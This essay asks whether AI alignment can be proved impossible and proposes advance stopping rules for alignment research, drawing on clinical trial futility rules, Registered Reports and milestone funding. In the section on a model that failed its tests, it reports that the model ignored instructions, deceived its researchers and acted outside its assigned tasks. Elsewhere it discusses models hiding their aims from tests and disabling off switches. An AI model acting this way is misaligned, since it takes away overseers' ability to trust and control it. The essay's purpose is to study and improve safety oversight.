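A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so reaching agreement this way could take impractically long. But the formula gives only an upper bound, so fewer messages might be enough.

To show that agreement must be slow, Nayebi needs a lower bound. The one proved in the same paper is that with M tasks and N participants, the hardest cases require a number of bits proportional to at least

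MN² log(1/ε).

This quantity doesn't depend on D. For one person, one AI system and one task, it is only about ten bits, even if their estimates must agree to within a thousandth. It becomes prohibitive only when the number of tasks or participants is enormous.

Nayebi also calculates how long participants with limited computing power might need to agree. For one task with a single possible state and two participants who start with the same beliefs, the bound on the number of steps has more than 26 billion digits. But with only one possible state, the participants have nothing to disagree about and need no messages, so the size of the bound reflects the method of proof rather than the difficulty of agreeing.

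The proofs still provide a good argument against trying to agree on everything. They would rule out an efficient way to teach an AI system a vast number of unrelated preferences, but would leave open an efficient way to agree on a few important limits. Nayebi advises choosing fewer objectives and simplifying the range of outputs that people have to check.

### Is a tiny failure rate good enough?

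Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for longer than most that advanced AI can't be controlled. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), his broadest statement of the case, argues that full control would require solving several problems known to have no general solution. It also gives a short argument in the style of Gödel. Suppose somebody orders a perfectly obedient system to disobey. The system can't obey that order without disobeying, so it can't be perfectly obedient. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy, notes that this kind of argument applies equally to people. It rules out literal obedience to every possible order, but developers don't need that, and a system that replied that the order made no sense would be harmless.

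Yampolskiy's more important argument is that no failure of a superintelligent system is acceptable, because a single one could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. In 2016 he contrasted AI safety with cybersecurity, where reducing the number of successful attacks counts as progress. Alfonseca and colleagues do not go as far. They admit that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people sensibly go on using their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

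The arithmetic supports some of this. If a system makes a billion independent decisions a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, there is about a 63% chance of at least one such failure each day. Großmann warns that rare failures add up when AI systems operate on a large scale. A failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter could be intolerable for a system that controls weapons.

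Even with Yampolskiy's reply, the undecidability theorems don't prove that safe AI is impossible. They set no minimum failure rate, and the heater program's failure rate is zero. No theorem can establish that only a zero failure rate is acceptable, because that is a judgement about risk. It depends on how bad a failure would be, whether people could recover from it and what they would lose by doing without the system. Yampolskiy gives a strong reason not to deploy a very powerful system based on ordinary testing. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether anyone can produce better evidence.

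### What a decisive proof would need

A proof could settle alignment as Wantzel's proof settled angle trisection only if it identified a property that every sufficiently capable system has and no acceptably safe system can have. The ability to run any program is not such a property, because the computer attached to the heater has it and is acceptably safe.

The proof would also need a definition of alignment that researchers in the field accept. Großmann argues that there isn't one, because human values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. If he is right, a general proof of impossibility is as far away as a general solution. Without an agreed definition, alignment researchers could respond to any theorem by disputing its definition of alignment, much as Hilbert disputed what Gödel had shown. A proof about a narrower goal, such as keeping a system from disabling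 its own off switch, would be harder to dismiss.

A decisive theorem that alignment is impossible would have to allow for what developers can do. They can choose which systems to build, restrict what those systems may change about themselves, and refuse actions that they can't verify. They can also accept some risk. The theorem would therefore have to show that every system above a stated level of capability fails more often than a stated rate, even with these precautions. If it were instead about how much work alignment takes, it would need a lower bound for realistic tasks, and not only for the worst cases.

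Finally, someone other than the proof's author would have to compare each assumption with real AI systems. Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables misled physicists for decades because too few of them checked its assumptions. None of the existing results meets these conditions, but they do justify giving up on a checker that could always correctly determine whether any finished AI system is aligned.

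## Stopping rules agreed in advance in medicine and research funding

Without a decisive proof, people have to judge a project from incomplete results. In medicine, scientific publishing and research funding, some organisations make part of that judgement before the results come in.

### Who sees a trial's early results

In a randomised clinical trial, investigators randomly assign patients to receive either a new treatment or a placebo or the usual care. In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, so the investigators can't tell early on whether the treatment works. Early results go instead to a *data monitoring committee*, usually a few doctors and a statistician who have no part in running the trial. At a point fixed beforehand, often when half the results are in, another statistician gives the committee a comparison of the groups.

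The committee looks for signs of harm, and sometimes for a benefit so clear that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. It may also look for *futility*, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end.

Most committees can only recommend stopping. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, therefore tells investigators to state in advance who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision. In the antibiotics trial described in *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy*, the investigators decide, but must explain in writing if they overrule the committee.

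Many futility rules are "non-binding", so a trial may continue after meeting the criterion for stopping. Statisticians accept this because they set the final standard of proof as if the futility rule did not exist. Ignoring the rule can waste money and patients' time, but it doesn't raise an ineffective drug's chance of passing above the limit the trial was designed to meet.

### A 4% chance of success

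Many futility rules use *conditional power*, the probability that a trial will end in success given its results so far and an assumption about the rest. Suppose a trial has two equal halves. The test statistic for each half, Z₁ or Z₂, is the difference between the groups divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The statistic for the whole trial is

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2,

and the trial succeeds if Z is above 1.96.

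Halfway through, Z₁ is 0.5, a slight advantage for the new treatment. The trial will succeed only if Z₂ is above 1.96 × √2 − 0.5, or about 2.27. If the trend continues, Z₂ will vary around an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it lands more than 1.77 standard deviations above that average is about 4%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption. Planners often make a trial large enough to have a 90% chance of success if the treatment works as well as they hope. If it does, Z₂ would average about 2.29, and the same trial would still have a 51% chance of success. Someone who believes in the treatment can therefore reasonably want to continue after seeing the same data, so planners need to choose the assumption before they see any results.

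They also have to choose a threshold. In *Adding colchicine to tocilizumab in hospitalized patients with severe COVID-19 pneumonia*, the investigators planned to consider stopping if the chance of success fell below 1%. The antibiotics trial uses 5%, and the melanoma trial in *Combining Hepatic Percutaneous Perfusion with Ipilimumab plus Nivolumab in advanced uveal melanoma* uses 10%. In the melanoma trial, the board makes its own decision after consulting the principal investigator, who may be the person most reluctant to stop. The table applies these thresholds to the imaginary trial above, assuming the trend continues.

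| Stop if the chance of success is below | Useless treatments stopped halfway | Treatments as good as planned stopped halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 2% |
| 5% | 71% | 4% |
| 10% | 77% | 6% |

Before the first patient enrols, a trial's planners can calculate how often their stopping rule will lead them to abandon a treatment that works, and compare that with how often it will cut short a trial of one that doesn't. Almost no other kind of concession allows this calculation. ALPAC and Lighthill, for example, had no way to estimate their chance of being wrong.

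### Two Alzheimer's drugs

In February 2017 Merck stopped a trial of verubecestat, a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease by blocking production of the protein amyloid. The trial's monitoring committee had told the company that there was virtually no chance of finding a benefit. In the full results, the drug had reduced amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%, but patients taking it declined about as fast as those on the placebo.

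Stopping saved Merck little, because all 1,958 patients had already enrolled and the trial had less than five months to run. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* points out that even stopping a trial at the midpoint saves less than half the cost, because so much of the money goes to setup and recruitment. The committee let a second trial, in people at an earlier stage of the disease, continue for another year. Merck then stopped it too, and on some measures the patients taking the drug had done worse than those on the placebo.

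Another company, Biogen, had a much more confusing experience with aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid. It ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in all. In March 2019 it stopped both after a planned futility analysis. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, that analysis combined the data from the two trials.

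The analysis assumed that the drug had a similar effect in both trials and that the effect stayed the same over time. Nobody had revisited these assumptions after Biogen changed the protocol during the trials. Because of the change, patients received different amounts of the drug at different times, and the pattern differed between the trials.

When Biogen looked again, it had three more months of data. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on the placebo, but in ENGAGE they had done slightly worse than those on the placebo. Biogen decided that the EMERGE result was correct and sought approval. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* describes how reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed. The clinical review called the EMERGE result "robust", while the statistical review expressed doubt that the trial still counted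 as well controlled.

*Conventional Versus New Treatment* recounts that ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the other abstained. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. Medicare, which insures older Americans, then restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness.

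The futility analysis of Biogen's aducanumab trials was badly designed, since it averaged two trials whose results were diverging. This flaw doesn't show that the drug worked, though it may well have had a small effect, since lecanemab, a similar antibody, later slowed decline by 27% in a trial that ran to its planned end. Only 55% of patients had completed the aducanumab trials, and data from the rest might have shown which trial was misleading. Biogen also controlled the decisions to stop and to reverse the stop, and it chose which trial to believe after seeing the results. A futility rule needs someone outside the company to check that its assumptions still hold whenever the trial changes.

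### Papers accepted before the results exist

Journals can counter *publication bias*, the tendency to publish fewer failures than successes, with *Registered Reports*, which they review in two stages. *Registered Reports Guidelines* explains that reviewers first see only the introduction, the proposed methods and any pilot data. They judge whether the question is important, the hypothesis plausible and the method sound. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. Reviewers see the results at the second stage, after the journal has made this commitment.

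Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the ordinary researchers' hypotheses also failed 56% of the time, and the only difference was that they left failures unpublished, about 54 of every 56 failures would have to go unpublished to reach 96%. Some researchers surely adjust their analysis until a failure looks like a success, which would reduce that number, but the two groups were probably also testing different kinds of ideas. Psychologists may choose a Registered Report for a claim they already doubt, and many of these papers repeated earlier experiments. The direct repetitions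 explain only a little of the difference, since excluding them raised the share of supported hypotheses to 50%.

The two samples also came from different journals and covered different topics. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. Matching doesn't control for how confident the researchers were beforehand, so some selection may remain.

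A journal's promise to publish seems to matter more than a public plan. Psychologists can also *preregister* a study, which means posting the hypotheses and planned analysis online without any commitment from a journal. In 193 published preregistered studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. A researcher who preregisters a study can still choose not to publish a disappointing result.

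An editor can make sure that failures are published but cannot end a line of research. Researchers can weaken even that assurance by stating a hypothesis so vaguely that almost any result fits. O'Mahony cites a study of preregistered plans in which raters agreed as little as 14% of the time on how many hypotheses a plan contained. Researchers can also withdraw a Registered Report after seeing the data, though many journals then publish a notice. O'Mahony also found that papers with more supported hypotheses received more citations in both groups, so success is still rewarded after publication.

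### Payment by milestone

Most public research grants run to their planned end with little interference. At the US defence agency DARPA and at ARPA-E, a similar agency that Congress created for energy research, further funding depends on *milestones*, which are technical results defined in advance. At a "go/no-go" review, the agency compares a project's results with the agreed target and decides whether the next phase will begin.

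ARPA-E's program directors see regular reports on each project they manage. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the law authorizes and obliges these directors to recommend ending projects that fall short. The agency's head makes the final decision. Program directors usually stay a few years, so many inherit projects someone else chose, which should make escalation of commitment less likely.

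Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal records to study how its staff use their power to change projects. The staff changed projects often, especially the timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that they shortened or cut produced fewer early results, such as papers and patents, than projects that had been about that size from the start. The staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have caused some of the shortfall. Either way, this is evidence that ARPA-E's managers act on bad news, and most grant programs lack such evidence.

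Stopping is harder when a project is large and has political support. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed eight projects to capture carbon dioxide from coal plants. The Energy Department had ended its agreements with four of them before construction, three others had withdrawn, and only one plant had operated. The department had plenty of warning about the four it ended, but senior officials had told staff to keep supporting projects that were missing their milestones. It spent $472 million on those four, almost $300 million more than it had planned to risk at that stage. ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank, credited the department with ending unsuccessful projects during the Obama years but warned that the conditions that had made this possible might not last.

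The US fusion program ties funding to milestones, so no one has to cancel a project that misses them. In 2023 the Energy Department chose eight companies to share an initial $46 million. Each company negotiates its own milestones and pays for the work upfront. The department reimburses part of the cost only after experts confirm the result. Commonwealth Fusion Systems received $8 million in 2025 after the department verified a test of one of its magnets.

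This arrangement protects taxpayers well but does much less to expose a failing design. Companies have an incentive to propose milestones they expect to reach, and they can ask to change them later. The payments are also small beside the $4 billion that Commonwealth has raised, so missing one would hardly stop the company. A missed payment might still warn investors if the department announced it, and that warning would be more informative than the many dates that fusion companies have set for themselves and then moved.

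The power to stop a project can also be abused. C3 News Magazine, which a conservative environmental group publishes, reports that the Energy Department ended 321 awards worth about $7.5 billion in October 2025. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, defended this partly by saying that projects had missed their milestones. Most of the awards were in states that had voted against the president, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had unlawfully singled out recipients in those states. Outsiders can check such a claim more easily if the agency publishes each project's milestones and results.

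### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists who defend rival theories often run different experiments and interpret the results by different standards. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they agree on one experiment and on what each theory predicts, and neutral researchers usually run it.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test so far. Global neuronal workspace theory proposes that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst of activity that involves the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory proposes that consciousness depends on how strongly a network acts on itself as a whole, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

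Supporters of both theories approved the design, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the supporters' involvement. They also made each side list exact brain regions before the main analysis, because earlier descriptions had been vague enough to fit many results.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while researchers recorded their brain activity. Some were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did and areas there would stay synchronised throughout.

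Each theory failed a test that its supporters had agreed was important. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded when an image appeared. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was shown, which was enough to pass that test, but the predicted lasting synchronisation did not appear.

Stanislas Dehaene, the leading supporter of workspace theory, replied that participants may have stopped thinking about each image before it vanished, so there was no second change in consciousness for the brain to broadcast. That could be true, but the design he had approved assumed that people saw each image for its full duration. *GNW theoretical framework*, a later defence of the theory, argues that the experiment confirmed several of the theory's predictions but couldn't test the central ones because every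 image was clearly visible, an objection that could also have been raised before the experiment.

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who replied for integrated information theory, blamed a shortage of electrodes in the early visual areas that mattered for synchronisation, which had only 12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the theory might have predicted the wrong frequency, and complained that the analysis had included electrodes that the original plan would have left out. The shortage of electrodes is a better excuse than Dehaene's, because anyone can verify it and nobody could fully control it. Doctors place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, and the pandemic had cut the number of patients from a planned 50 to 34.

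In Lakatos's terms, both replies changed the protective belt. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this, pointing out that theorists could change their claims about where consciousness happens in the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core, which the experiment did not test. Following Lakatos, they treated failed predictions as more informative than successful ones, and they gave no overall verdict.

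No one in an adversarial collaboration has the power to stop either program. But the theories' own supporters signed a paper that records the failures alongside their excuses, so other researchers can judge those excuses. Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, reports that the project still fell into the kind of conflict it was meant to avoid. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

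Later collaborations have tried to make their results harder to dispute. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, which describes another test of integrated information theory, fixes in advance a statistical scheme for combining the results of several experiments. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories against each other again in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can place electrodes where they need them.

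In 1998, Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that somebody would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded the bet and handed over the wine in June 2023, and Nautilus reports that the results of this experiment supported the decision. He has not, however, given up integrated information theory.

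## How an alignment agenda could signal failure early

When Merck ended its trials of verubecestat, patients stopped taking the drug, but when an alignment agenda ends, developers go on building the systems it aimed to make safe. Researchers who abandon an agenda therefore have to tell the developers who planned to rely on its method, as well as their own funders.

A good result is also weaker evidence in alignment than in medicine. A method can work on every model people can supervise and then fail on one that recognises tests and hides its aims. Developers also run many of the tests themselves, on products they want to sell. Drug companies want good results too, but they have to persuade a regulator before they sell anything, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough.

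### Anthropic's promise to sound the alarm

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three situations. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are nearly sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI. In that case, Anthropic said it would collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If the situation were almost that bad, it might instead support halting AI progress while everyone worked on safety.

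Anthropic's promise to raise an alarm about its own product is a significant one for a company to make, but it is not yet a stopping rule because it doesn't specify a test, a date or a person who would decide. Anthropic wrote that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the alignment problem is insoluble. It didn't say how many techniques would have to fail, and it described its research plans as short-term bets that it expected to keep changing. Because the company can always try another bet, Feyerabend's question of why it should not wait a little longer always applies.

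Anthropic pointed out that the worst situations "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created", so the warning signs may come suddenly. It concluded that it should act as if it might be in such a situation unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

The closest current version of the promise is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The new promise is stronger in one respect, because stopping would hurt the company far more than raising an alarm. But in 2023 Anthropic put the burden of proof on the optimists, whereas now the company would stop only if its own leaders changed their minds, and Amodei doesn't say what would change his. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On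 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. If that is right, Amodei's belief would be one of the last things to change.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI went further than promising when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,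 cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

So an alignment test can stop a valuable product, even when the developer runs the test. But this decision was about one model, and outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI's alignment methods had reached a limit or one training run had gone wrong in a way the next could fix. A developer can also keep producing new versions until one passes, so anyone interpreting a pass needs to know how many versions failed before it. If each version of a badly aligned model had a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of seven would pass is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

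OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and a new internal process for reporting them twelve days before it confirmed the cancellation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Incident counts are useful but hard to interpret, because better reporting raises the count even if the models behave no worse.

### What a safety case would expose

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation,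 because models show new and complicated behaviour at each level of capability.

Safety cases could help people notice a failing agenda, because they connect each claim to the method behind it. Suppose a developer argues that a model has no hidden aims because an interpretability tool found none. If the tool later fails a fair test, that part of the argument has no support, and the developer must find other evidence or stop. Without a written case, outsiders may not know the developer relied on the tool.

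In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover (2026) opposes making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks safety cases would take effect too late. The means of slowing development should be tested before the danger is close, and thieves could steal a model, or the recipe for one, before the company asked permission to use it. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests on which their models might behave badly.

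A regulator could deal with the last problem by making the tests compulsory. Westover's point about convincing cases is more serious, but safety cases could still be useful. If nobody can write a convincing case for a dangerous model, a strict auditor would reject every one, and the rejections would signal that alignment research had not succeeded. However, auditors may not be willing to be that strict.

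### Outside assessors and private evidence

Auditors also need to see what the developer sees. In November 2026 OpenAI began embedding outside assessors in the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

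An assessor working inside a company could check the company's claims about an alignment method against the original test results, including results the company would rather not publish. This helps outsiders only if the assessor is free to report the findings.

A developer may have good reason to keep some of the evidence private, because publishing it could help others build more powerful AI. MIRI gave a similar reason for its secrecy, and outsiders couldn't check its conclusion. The developer could partly solve this by showing the private evidence to a second assessor, who would publish only whether the first assessor's conclusion follows from it.

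### Who keeps track of what was dropped

Nobody can learn from an agenda's failure if the agenda disappears from view. Arb Research, a small research firm, has published three annual reviews of technical AI safety, and its reviewers try to record what didn't work out as well as new projects. For the third review, they processed a year of alignment papers and forum posts and arranged about 800 links by agenda.

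The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They also say they tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but mostly failed. Wentworth's Alice, who published nothing, would not appear in such a review. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a company abandoning a plan that it never published. For OpenAI, the review listed no public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment.

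Many of the entries include a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The theory for sparse autoencoders, for example, was that breaking a model's activity into its basic components would let people identify deception. Each entry could also include the result that would lead the theory's supporters to give it up. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the review and funds alignment research, could ask grant applicants to name that result.

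### An invented stop condition

In this hypothetical example, a group is building an interpretability tool that it expects to reveal a model's hidden aims. In January 2027, the group, its funder and a developer that wants to use the tool sign the following agreement.

| Part | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the hidden aim in each of 200 modified copies of an AI model released in the previous six months |
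| Baseline | AI agents that audit half of the copies without the tool, by questioning them, reading their written reasoning and searching the training data |
| Threshold | The same kind of agents, using the tool as well on the other half, must find at least 10 more aims |
| Date | 31 December 2027. A tool that isn't ready by then has failed |
| Judge | An outside evaluator plants the aims, keeps them secret, assigns the copies at random, runs the audits and earns the same fee whatever the result |
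| Action | The judge publishes the result within 30 days. If the tool fails, the funder stops paying for this use of it and the developer removes it from its safety cases |

As with a futility rule in a medical trial, the three parties can calculate in advance how often this agreement would lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the agents find 40% of the aims without the tool. The number found in 100 audits then has a variance of 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24. The difference between two such groups has a variance of 48, or a standard deviation of about 7. If the tool adds nothing, it will still reach the threshold by chance about 9% of the time. If it raises the success rate to 60%, it will miss the threshold about 7% of the time. Testing only 100 copies and requiring a lead of 5 would roughly double both risks. The parties may decide that 200 audits are worth the money, especially since AI agents do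 the work.

Requiring a recent model keeps the group from succeeding on a system that nobody uses any more. A pass would still show only that the tool can find planted aims. An aim that developed by itself during training might look different inside the model, so a tool that passes should face a harder test the next year. A failure would be more informative, because a tool that can't find planted aims is unlikely to find subtler ones. The agreement also ends only one use of the tool. Someone who thinks it would help with another task can propose a new test, which reduces the risk of giving up on too much, as readers of *Perceptrons* did.

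Monitoring models' written reasoning is another agenda with a measurable point of failure, because testers can track the hardest problems models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Those problems have been getting harder.

### Objections to setting conditions

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. A group whose funding depends on finding planted aims will practise on planted aims, and may end up with a tool that is good for little else. The judge can make this harder by choosing how to plant the aims only after the group has handed over the tool, but some tuning to the test is inevitable. Tuning makes the test easier to pass, so a pass becomes weaker evidence and a failure becomes stronger evidence. It is therefore much less of a problem for a stopping rule, which relies on failures, than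 for a developer who trains a model against an alignment test and then offers the pass as proof that the model is safe.

A more difficult objection is that a one-year deadline would end slow theoretical work. No one could write a table like the one above for agent foundations, and a funder who had demanded measurements from Copernicus's followers would have waited nearly three centuries. A funder can address this by testing most projects within a year or two and giving a few theoretical ones five or ten years. The long projects still need some check. For instance, every few years a mathematician from outside the group could judge whether the problems it is solving are still connected to the one it started with, a question that someone needed to raise about Carnap's program.

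Anthropic also recommends a portfolio, but because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Portfolios have a drawback that their supporters seldom mention: some agendas are always still running, so no single failure counts against the whole portfolio. A funder or developer could correct for this by setting a condition for the portfolio as a whole. It might commit that, if no method for detecting hidden aims has passed its test by the end of 2028, it will announce that it knows of no reliable way to detect them. A few such conditions would let outsiders check whether Anthropic was keeping its 2023 promise.

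A ten-year project is a poor investment if very capable systems arrive in three years, so whether funders can wait for results depends partly on the people who set the pace of AI development.

Researchers who expect to lose their jobs if they fail will refuse to sign a stop condition, or will negotiate one so lenient that they can't trigger it. A funder could promise another year of salaries, to be spent on different work, to any group that runs the agreed test, publishes everything and fails, much as journals accept Registered Reports before the results exist. Groups that pass would get longer grants, so nobody would gain by failing on purpose. If ten groups each cost $1 million a year and six fail, the guarantee would cost $6 million. Without it, most of those six would probably have asked for another year on the old project. MIRI also had money in hand when it admitted failure in 2020.

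A guarantee of this kind would do little inside a company, where a failed agenda can delay a product. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If a careful developer admits failure and stops, a less careful one may take the lead.

The argument about rivals is a good reason not to expect one company to stop by itself, but a weak reason to keep a failure secret. Learning that a detector doesn't work wouldn't help a rival build a more powerful model, and it might keep the rival from relying on a bad detector. The argument is also weaker when the rivals are Chinese. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies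 train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods.

### Who has to act on the signal

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. These are building more capable AI safely, judging how risky it is, and holding development back when necessary. A stop condition helps people judge risk, but it helps hold development back only if somebody with the power to do so has agreed to respond. Researchers and funders can end an agenda, and a developer can withhold its own model, but only a government can make every developer in a country wait.

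In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers could not agree on how to respond. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

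Amodei's second essay, published at the end of that month, is more specific. He wants a law requiring companies to assess risks, including alignment risks, each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as described. The government could block a release, or even training inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

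The power to block would let someone other than the developer act when an alignment method fails. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this power but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Setting conditions in advance would settle some of these disputes. Lawmakers could require each risk assessment to list the alignment methods it depends on, along with each method's test and result. An official would then need a reason to accept an assessment that depended on a failed method.

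Amodei also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026)). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

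Several forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Forecaster | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
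| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Lifland | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
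| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power | Larsen and Dean | About a year until rapid self-improvement |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods have a similar weakness, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates come from people who want a much larger slowdown. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. The process they model hasn't happened yet, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

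Even so, the waiting periods would have to be several times more effective than forecast to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. He wrote then that this much time could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that getting them will require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85.

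A delay after an alignment agenda fails is best judged against the time it takes to develop a replacement. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders before they had a clear result, and MIRI spent three years on its private project. If the hypothetical tool failed its test in December 2027 and the developer delayed training by six weeks, the developer would still have a gap in its safety case when training began.

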